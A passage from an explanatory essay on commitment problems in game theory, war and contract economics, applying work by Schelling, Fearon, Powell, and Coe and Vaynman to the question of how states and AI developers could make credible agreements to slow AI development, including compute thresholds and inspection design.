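# Commitment devices for states and firms, and how technology could make agreements on AI credible

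## What makes a promise or a threat binding

A commitment device is an arrangement that a party makes in advance to remove some of its own later options, or make them less attractive, so that others will believe its promise or threat. Examples include collateral on a loan and the hostages whom kings sent to live at rivals' courts. Economists and political scientists study such devices because parties often fail to strike deals that all of them want, even without malice or misunderstanding. One side has to act first, or act without seeing what the other does, and the other side would then gain by breaking its word. When a deal that everyone prefers fails because somebody cannot credibly promise to keep it, the parties have a commitment problem. Governments and companies that might like to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) together have this problem, since each would have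 to hold back while unsure whether its rivals were doing the same.

### A small game, solved backwards

Suppose there are two AI developers, A and B. A can choose to slow down first, and B promises to follow. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If A slows down and B races ahead, B gets 4 and A gets 0. If A doesn't slow down, there is no deal and each gets 1. The payoffs stand for whatever each developer values, such as profit, safety or national standing.

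Such a game can be solved by working backward from the last move. If A has slowed down, B chooses between 3 and 4, and takes 4. A can foresee this, so A is choosing between 0 (slow down) and 1 (carry on), and carries on. Both finish with 1, although both would rather have had 3, and B's promise made no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* works through almost the same game with two prisoners who have agreed not to confess. Talking beforehand does not help them, and neither does letting one prisoner watch the other move first. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk".

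A won't slow down because B could then race ahead and get 4 instead of 3. If B could destroy its own ability to race ahead, A would slow down and B would get 3 instead of 1. B would lose nothing, because A was never going to give it the chance to get 4. B could also keep the option but accept a penalty of size *p* for exploiting A. Exploiting A would then leave B with 4 − *p*, which is worse than 3 whenever *p* is greater than 1. Any penalty above 1 is therefore enough, provided it is certain to follow if B exploits A. Since B then has no reason to exploit A, the penalty is never imposed.

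A set of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) if no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. Without the penalty, the game's only equilibrium outcome is no deal. A promise or threat is credible if its maker would find it best to carry it out when the time comes. B's promise is not credible on its own, but a penalty of 2 makes it credible. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it out of self-interest, with no outside authority to compel it. A fine from a court can make B's promise credible, but the agreement is then not self-enforcing because it depends on the court.

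### Two games that look alike

If A and B choose at the same time, the same payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets a higher payoff from racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race. In a variant of this game, racing against a partner who holds back yields 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same.

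| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them might leave to chase a hare. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) describes players who must weigh mutual benefit against personal risk, and who need some trust to reach the better result. With the numbers above, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

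In a stag hunt, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough to secure restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side with the same evidence still does better by cheating, so only a change in the payoffs will help. A commitment device can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, as in the second table, which is the first with a penalty of 2 for racing while the partner holds back. Even then, when moves are simultaneous and the penalty is *p*, restraint is worth the risk only if each side puts the chance of the other's restraint above 1/*p*. A penalty for racing whatever the partner does is stronger, because at any size above 1 it makes holding back the better choice in every case.

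Repeated interaction can also make a promise binding, without any commitment device. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 4 to a lone defector and 1 to its victim, and supposes that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Players either always defect or cooperate until the other player defects, then defect from then on. Two cooperators can expect 7.5 each in total, while a defector who meets a cooperator can expect only 7, from 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, so cooperation is self-enforcing. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, because two defectors can expect 5 each, while a cooperator who meets a defector can expect 4. With these payoffs, cooperation is self-enforcing only if the chance of another round is above one half, so repetition won't deter a party that expects a single breach to settle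 the contest for good.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling did most to bring these ideas into the study of conflict. The central idea, as he wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got this idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

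Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing a $16,000 limit achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. Seeing this, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, since the third party will otherwise get nothing when the house sells for $16,000. Betting with many people at once would make that harder.

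In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the moment arrives. He suggested the word "warning" for cases in which the speaker would have reason to act anyway, as a householder would in calling the police on a trespasser. Only a threat needs a commitment behind it. Contrary to the common view, Schelling argued, a threat can work even if it would hurt the threatener at least as much as the target. The target must believe that the threatener has left himself no better choice, and this can depend on how large a penalty the threatener can impose on himself for backing down. In one of the book's games, one player needs a penalty of at least 4 to bind itself and the other needs only 3. If the available penalties are larger than 3 but smaller than 4, only the second player can threaten, and it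 wins.

Slantchev (2014), in a set of lecture notes titled *National Security Strategy*, calculates what a state can gain from an irrevocable move in a crisis. If one state escalates and the other backs down, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5, and if neither does, each gets 0. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers most reasonable, each state escalates with probability one fifth and has an expected payoff of −0.2. If one state visibly makes itself unable to back down, the other's best response is to give way, and the committed state gets 1. Automatic retaliation is the extreme version of such a commitment. The committed state gains at its rival's expense, whereas B's self-denial in the opening game left A better off too.

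Slantchev observes that a threat burdens the party that makes it when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. A commitment device that backs a successful threat may therefore never have to operate, while one that backs a promise has to hold for as long as the agreement lasts.

Promises interested Schelling because they are hard to make binding. Law textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company without it. A kidnapper may want to free his victim, and the victim may gladly swear silence, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. When a promise can't be made binding, the parties can sometimes change what they are bargaining over. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use, for example, may have to destroy its usefulness. The parties can also divide the bargain into smaller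 steps. Two donors who each pledge a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other gives too, can pay in small alternating instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

### Plans that stop being optimal

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a government with stable, benevolent aims has the same problem with its own citizens. Suppose it wants no houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will build no levees, and if people believed this, nobody would build there. But once houses stand on the plain, the best thing to do is protect them. People foresee this and build, and the army's engineers then build dams to protect the houses. Patents pose the same problem. The prospect of protection encourages invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone copy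 it.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice taking earlier decisions as given. The consistent policy differs from the optimal one because it ignores the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. By the time the government chooses tomorrow's policy, it can no longer influence what people did today. They stress that the policymaker is not being short-sighted and may have weighed the whole future correctly. The government lacks a mechanism that makes later policymakers honour the expectations on which others have acted, such as a law against building on the plain. B in the opening game is in the government's position, and may be sincere when it gives its word.

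### Devices and signals

A costly gesture can look like a commitment without being one. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders try to convince other states. They tie their hands when they create costs they will suffer later if they don't follow through, such as voters' anger after a public pledge. They sink costs when they spend something now, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this analysis with clarifying the distinction between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused.

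A sunk cost does not change the later choice. It can only signal what kind of party incurred it, and for a promise like B's it may not do even that. Suppose A cannot tell whether it faces an exploiter, who would get 4 by racing ahead, or a decent B, who would get only 2 that way and so prefers the 3 from keeping its promise. The decent B might try to prove itself by burning money. Being trusted raises its payoff from 1 to 3, so it would burn up to 2. But being trusted raises the exploiter's payoff from 1 to 4, so the exploiter would burn up to 3 and could match any amount the decent B was willing to burn. A penalty on exploitation works better because it removes the exploiter's gain without reducing the decent B's payoff.

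Real cases usually combine the two types. If B scraps equipment that only a cheat would need, it both gives up something of value and removes an option. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs are fixed but fall due later, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. The signaller incurs reducible costs now and can offset them later by keeping its word, as with a deposit. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low, while the other three types did so only when they were high.

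### Seeing a breach and answering it

Treating the penalty on B as certain assumed that somebody would notice the breach. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that enforcement depends both on an authority able to punish and on an ability to discern whether punishment is due. The second is verification, which means establishing whether a party is keeping to the terms. Enforcement in the narrow sense means preventing or punishing a breach. Either can exist without the other. Inspectors may document a violation that no one has the power or the will to punish, and a strict court cannot punish cheating that is never brought before it. If B's exploitation is detected only half the time, the penalty has to be above 2 rather than above 1. Between states, Schelling added, the only punishment anyone can guarantee is the injured side's denunciation of the agreement, which also requires that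 side to know about the breach.

When parties cannot observe what they care about, they often base their agreement on something they can observe. In an example from Schelling's essay, a man who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot see how the voter voted, so he may have to make payment depend on whether his candidate wins.

Computation is most of what outsiders can see of AI development. Developers produce a modern AI system by training it. Computers process vast amounts of text, images or practice tasks and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. This requires specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ of these per second performs nearly 10²²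 in a hundred days, and ten thousand such chips perform nearly 10²⁶. An agreement can set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which its rules apply. The parties use this count as a proxy for what the finished system can do, which is their real concern. The same chips also run finished models, so observers can't conclude from a busy data centre alone that anyone is training a new one.

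Four questions help to judge any commitment device: what its terms depend on, who can see a breach, what a breach triggers, and who can undo the device. The bet on the house depends on the sale price, which is one recorded number, whereas a limit on AI training would depend on a count of operations inside the promising party's own buildings. Anyone who learns the price can see a breach of the bet, but a rival government may have no access to the data centre. A buyer who breaks his commitment forfeits $5,000, which is enough because he could never gain more than $4,000 by paying above his limit. However, the third party can undo the bet, and the seller could pay him a modest sum to do so.

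## Why states cannot easily bind themselves

The house buyer in Schelling's example could bind himself because a court would make him pay if he lost his bet. Governments have no such court above them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, and many have argued that it causes war because nothing stops states from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that this argument is incomplete. Both sides lose something by fighting, so they ought to be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war, and the lack of a world government does not by itself explain why they fail to find one.

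### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a stretch of land that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

A settlement that gives A a share *x* leaves B with 1 − *x*. A prefers it to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means *x* is less than *p* + *b*. So both sides prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined cost of war, which a settlement avoids. In his illustration, two players can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight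 for it at even odds, which costs each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The result assumes that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure share worth the same on average, and that the parties can divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible, like the Spanish throne in the quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states can pay each other or trade one issue against another, and Fearon mentions mafia families that shared out construction contracts by lottery. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem as well. Two states could draw lots at the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting, but nothing would hold the loser to the result.

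Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might fight. One is private information. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of the money can satisfy both. They cannot reach a shared estimate just by talking, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. The other reason is a commitment problem, which can arise even when the two sides agree on each side's odds of winning.

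Powell argues that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, so ignorance does not explain well why they keep fighting. Britain likewise became less willing to accommodate Hitler during 1939 as it grew more certain of his aims.

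### Striking first, and giving up strong positions

One kind of commitment problem arises when attacking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise not to shoot first, because there is no sheriff to enforce the promise and a dead victim cannot retaliate.

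Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability 0.65 if A attacked first but only 0.35 if B did, and war would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of the value at stake. A will refrain from attacking only if peace gives it at least 0.55 of that value. B can also expect 0.55 from attacking first, so it will refrain only if A's share is at most 0.45. No split meets both conditions. Bargains that both sides prefer to war still exist, but neither side can trust the other to keep them. This problem arises whenever striking first rather than second raises A's chance of winning by more than the combined damage to both sides, measured as a fraction of the value at stake.

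Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often caused a war on its own. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable bargains, which makes other obstacles to agreement more dangerous.

A second kind of commitment problem arises when states dispute something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to extract more concessions later. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wanted to avoid it.

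In later work, Fearon showed that this mechanism leads to war only when a concession suddenly raises one side's chance of winning, as when a mountain pass changes hands. If each small concession shifts the military balance only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the division without fighting. Powell calculated that if war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single concession has to raise the receiver's chance of winning by a quarter or more. Powell considers jumps of that size less plausible.

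### When power is about to shift

The third kind of commitment problem arises when one state expects to grow weaker relative to another. Fearon considers it more common than the first-strike kind. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war in the first period with probability 0.7, but its chance falls to 0.2 in the second. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a first-period war gets the prize in both periods.

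If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 of a total prize of 2, less the cost of 0.1, or 1.3. B can expect 0.5. If they keep the peace, A can receive at most the whole first-period prize of 1. In the second period, war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A, so if B makes the offers by then, it will offer A just 0.1, and A will have to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

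| Outcome | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, with B free to set the later split | 1.1 at most | 0.9 at least |
| Peace, with B bound to leave A 0.4 later | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Provided that A keeps the whole first prize, a binding promise by B to leave A between 0.3 and 0.5 in the second period, such as 0.4, would make both sides better off than war. But when the second period comes, B will do better by offering 0.1, and A knows this from the start. As Fearon stresses, a declining state in this position fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. Neither side has misjudged the other or wants war for its own sake.

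German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power partly for this reason. A stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that proposing it was pointless. He quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he also cites Jack Levy's argument that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. Fearon notes that Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he thinks the preventive motive mainly made German leaders more willing to take risks.

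### Powell's common mechanism

Powell asked how much a rising state can credibly offer to avoid a war. It can give up the whole prize today, but nobody would believe a promise to keep less tomorrow than it could get by fighting then. In the example, B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting in the second period, so it can credibly leave A at most 0.3. B's best offer is therefore worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to A, the same as war.

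A fights because B will make the later offers and keep the gains from peace. If A made the later offers, it would get 0.3 in the second period and would be indifferent between war and peace. If A's chance of winning were about to fall to 0.1 instead of 0.2, B's best credible offer would be worth at most 1.2 to A, whoever made the later offers, so A would fight. If A's chance were about to fall only to 0.5, B would have to leave A 0.4 in the second period, and they could keep the peace.

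Powell shows more generally that conflict is unavoidable when the increase in what the rising side can secure by fighting is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the whole prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting now. In the example, the amount B can secure rises by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, and the surplus is also 0.2 (2 − 1.3 − 0.5).

The same rule covers Fearon's other two cases. A state that negotiates when it could have struck first gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. A state that gives up a strategic position also shifts power to its rival. In all three cases, the danger comes from large, rapid shifts. If power shifts slowly, the declining state loses little in any one period, and the rising state can compensate it for each loss as it happens.

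Historical cases seldom isolate this mechanism, because real crises also involve bluffing and mistakes. Quek tested it in the laboratory in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) and found that conflict became much more frequent when the players faced a commitment problem. This supports the theory's logic, although people bargaining in a laboratory have far less at stake than governments do.

### Inspections that reveal too much

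A rising state could seemingly bind itself through an arms agreement, by promising not to build the weapons that would shift the balance of power and letting its rivals check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that secrecy about weapons is a choice, because a government can always show that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access. They ask why governments so rarely give inspectors that access.

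"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that a deal must meet two requirements. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state is deterred from it. They must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum, so no deal is possible if the minimum is above the maximum.

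Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that when openness carries no military risk, a deal is always possible, however much the inspected state could gain by arming. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. It would be no worse off for having signed, and both sides would save the costs of arming.

In Iraq in the 1990s, openness to inspectors conflicted with security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The office that concealed the programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have shown his enemies how he was protected while the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams.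 Many American officials took Iraq's resistance as proof that it had weapons to hide, and the 2003 invasion followed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the two countries would have avoided the war.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have revealed the change. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have exposed how few weapons it had in stock. Aircraft, like AI, are a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a further difficulty with such technology in *Dual Use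 Deception*. States may want to limit the military applications, but they do not want to lose the valuable civilian ones.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict by redesigning the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time, but it later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, provided for narrower access. At one production site a sensor checked whether each missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest having a neutral third party carry out the inspections and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would then have to believe that nobody had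 infiltrated the third party, a condition that the inspections in Iraq had not met.

### Do states keep only the treaties that ask little?

Scholars led by Abram and Antonia Chayes, known to their critics as the managerial school, found that states generally comply with treaties even though punishment is rare. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, limited administrative capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended technical help and discussion over sanctions.

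In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that this evidence supported a much weaker conclusion. They imagined a school board member who sees orchestras make few mistakes after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. States may likewise sign only treaties that they would keep without much enforcement. Judging a compliance rate therefore requires knowing the treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues measure by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

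They illustrated this with a model of two countries that would each charge 100 percent tariffs without a treaty. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs for a number of periods. Threatening just two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, so they require longer punishments. Given the value the model places on future trade, even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

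Arms control partly fits this pattern. SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let submarine-launched missiles increase. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later agreements were stricter, and the START treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues doubt that START required much restraint, since the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building weapons was disappearing. Trade agreements did become steadily more demanding, and the punishment for breaking them became stronger too. A country that lost a case could block retaliation under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization, but now retaliation goes ahead unless all members agree to stop it.

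The interwar naval treaties are harder to classify. Coe and Vaynman count them as a partial success, because they restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade without any inspections. Downs and colleagues count them among the worst for compliance. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Both descriptions can be right, since spies could spot a secret battleship but not a few thousand extra tons. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about. Critics of arms control at NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, write that in recent decades the United States has also been reluctant to act on known breaches, because it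 wanted to protect the negotiating process.

The argument about depth means that a perfect record of compliance with an AI agreement would prove little if the agreement's compute threshold was higher than anything the parties had planned to use. It does not prove that better enforcement would produce deeper treaties, because strongly enforced agreements are rare, as Downs and colleagues acknowledge, and there is little to compare.

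### Constitutions, guarantors and exit clauses

A government can sometimes bind itself by sharing power at home. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines the English Crown, which had often failed to honour its debts. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The government was soon able to borrow far more than before, because many people in Parliament had an interest in seeing lenders repaid and now had a share of power. A foreign government has no such share of power in another country. If voters and legislators would also like to see a rival fall behind, giving them more control over their government does not make a promise to that rival any safer.

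An outside power can also guarantee an agreement. Walter (1997) noted in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that between 1940 and 1990 negotiations ended 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. The parties to a civil war usually have to disarm and join a single state, and whoever disarms first can't defend itself against the other. Walter found that settlements tended to hold when an outside power promised to protect the parties during this period. The guarantor has to be strong enough to punish either side and willing to do so. No outside power could easily do this for the United States and China, which themselves guarantee the safety of others.

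Most arms treaties also let a party leave after giving notice. An exit clause makes signing less risky, and the notice period gives the other side some time to respond. But the treaty then binds a party only for as long as it wants to stay. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which had allowed observation flights, as the Dutch security think tank HCSS (2024) records.

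New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. This left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein (2026) in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. They also mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had proposed keeping the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. By August the two sides were not talking, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). At the end of September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

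In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But China, which has a smaller arsenal, was resisting President Trump's push for a three-way treaty, Outlook India reported in *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026).

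Changes of government are a threat to such agreements, but Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make arms control between adversaries possible.

### Would a coming lead in AI lead to war?

Some writers on AI apply the theory of preventive war to the race between the leading powers. Suppose the first country to build AI far better than its rivals' could use it to disable their nuclear forces or to grow its economy to many times the size of theirs. A rival that expected this would be in A's position, facing a large and rapid loss of power. The leader might sincerely promise to share the benefits and leave others alone. But once it had its advantage, nobody could hold it to that promise, so the rival might prefer to attack while it still could.

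The argument follows from its assumptions, but changing them can reverse the result. A's losses from a war between nuclear powers could be far greater than 0.1. If they were 0.5, attacking now would be worth 0.9, and A would do better to take the first prize of 1 and expect nothing afterwards. Those who fear a preventive war can answer that a country facing permanent subjection has more to lose than the second prize in the example, and would accept greater losses in war to avoid it. The dispute is then about how much power an AI lead would bring, which the theory cannot determine.

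No government knows the answer either. If A thought its odds were as likely to stay at 0.7 as to fall to 0.2, it could expect 0.35 on average in the second period. Peace could then be worth 1.35, slightly more than war. But uncertainty does not always favour peace, because a frightened government may overestimate the danger.

The example also assumed that war would settle both periods, but an attack on data centres might only delay a rival that kept its researchers, its chip supply and copies of its software. If a war in the first period settled only that period's prize, A could expect 0.6 from it and another 0.1 later, well below the 1.1 that peace could offer. To remove the threat for good, A might have to defeat and occupy the other country, which is hardly realistic against a nuclear power.

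The leading country can also reduce its rivals' motive to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting or giving away some sources of its strength, because this can spare it an attack. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. An AI leader might give rivals access to its systems or slow its own progress. Slower progress helps directly in Powell's account, since gradual shifts in power leave more room for bargains. But rivals would need a way to confirm the slowdown, and the leader would have to give them enough evidence without exposing secrets they could use to catch up or attack.

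Coe and Vaynman's result suggests that even a very tempting advantage need not prevent a deal if rivals could monitor AI development closely and safely, because they could respond as soon as the leader broke its word. This applies best to progress that depends on visible decisions, such as starting a huge training run, and less well if many small improvements, spread over ordinary commercial work, add up to a decisive lead.

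Without such monitoring, a government that fears falling behind still has options short of war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, it can respond with sanctions, covert action or an arms build-up of its own. These also burden the state that uses them, but the theory gives no reason to expect an invasion when one of them would be a lighter burden. Fear of falling behind may therefore lead a state to race instead of attack.

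## Why firms cannot easily bind themselves, and what became of AI companies' promises

Companies often have trouble committing themselves, even though they, unlike governments, have courts that will enforce their contracts. If A and B in the opening game were companies, it seems they could write the penalty for racing ahead into a contract. But some promises concern things that no court can check, and others fail because both parties later prefer to drop them. Much of what a company promises the public is not in a contract at all, so its managers can rewrite it.

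### What a contract cannot hold in place

Economists distinguish between what the parties to a contract can see and what they can prove to a judge. Two business partners may both know that one of them has stopped making an effort, but the other can't easily win a lawsuit over it. A developer's promise to take adequate precautions with an AI model is similarly hard to enforce, because experts disagree about what is adequate. The parties can instead tie the contract to something a judge can establish, such as a date or a number of chips, but then one side can comply with the terms and still defeat their purpose.

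Even when a contract's terms are clear, the parties can undo the commitment by renegotiating. Suppose a bank lends money to a factory and can close it if the owner misses a payment. The equipment would fetch $40 million at auction, while the factory would bring in $70 million if the owner kept running it. When he misses the payment, both sides do better if the bank leaves the factory open and takes, say, $55 million of its earnings. The owner can foresee this, so the threat of closure does little to deter him. A court won't enforce the original contract if neither party wants it to. A developer could promise its customers to withdraw a model that failed a safety test, but if the model was useful and the danger fell mostly on other people, the customers might gladly waive the promise.

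A company's internal rules are weaker still. Managers can dismiss employees who ignore a safety policy, but whoever can adopt the policy can usually replace it. Outsiders cannot hold the company to the old version unless a contract or law gives them that right. American regulators can punish a company for deceiving its customers, but a company that announces a change before acting on it has generally not deceived anyone.

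### Hold-up

A party can also lose its bargaining position by spending money on a deal. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) analysed this in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, using the example of a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher. The press costs $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 a day to run, so the printer just breaks even at the agreed price of $5,500 a day. Once the press is installed, he could get only $1,000 a day for it elsewhere.

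The publisher can now threaten to leave unless the price comes down. At any price above $2,500 a day, which covers the running costs and the $1,000, the printer does better to keep printing than to take the press away. The publisher can therefore push the price down by up to $3,000 a day. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for printing on the same press, the first can push it down by only $2,000. Economists call this tactic hold-up. A printer who expects it will refuse to install the press, and then both sides lose a deal they wanted.

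Klein and colleagues argued that companies often avoid hold-up by merging, since a publisher has no reason to exploit a press it owns. Their best-known case is General Motors, which bought car bodies from Fisher Body under a ten-year contract signed in 1919. In their account, Fisher took advantage of the contract by refusing to build plants next to General Motors' plants, until General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. The economist Ronald Coase later examined the history and denied that any hold-up had taken place. Joskow (1987) provided better evidence in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, finding that coal mines and power stations signed longer contracts when they had invested more in equipment useful only to each other.

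An agreement between AI developers could create a hold-up problem. Suppose one developer has to install $100 million of monitoring equipment before its rival does, and the equipment would be worth only $20 million for any other purpose. The rival could then demand concessions worth up to $80 million before installing its half. To reduce this risk, the developers could take turns investing small amounts, like Schelling's donors to the Red Cross, or each could give the other something valuable to hold, as merchants once exchanged hostages. A merger would be difficult, because competition authorities would probably object if the developers were in the same country, and national governments would probably object if they were in different ones.

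### A seller who competes with itself

In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), Coase described a commitment problem between a company and its own future management. He imagined a person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner would gain by selling more at a lower one. Buyers who expected this would not pay the high price.

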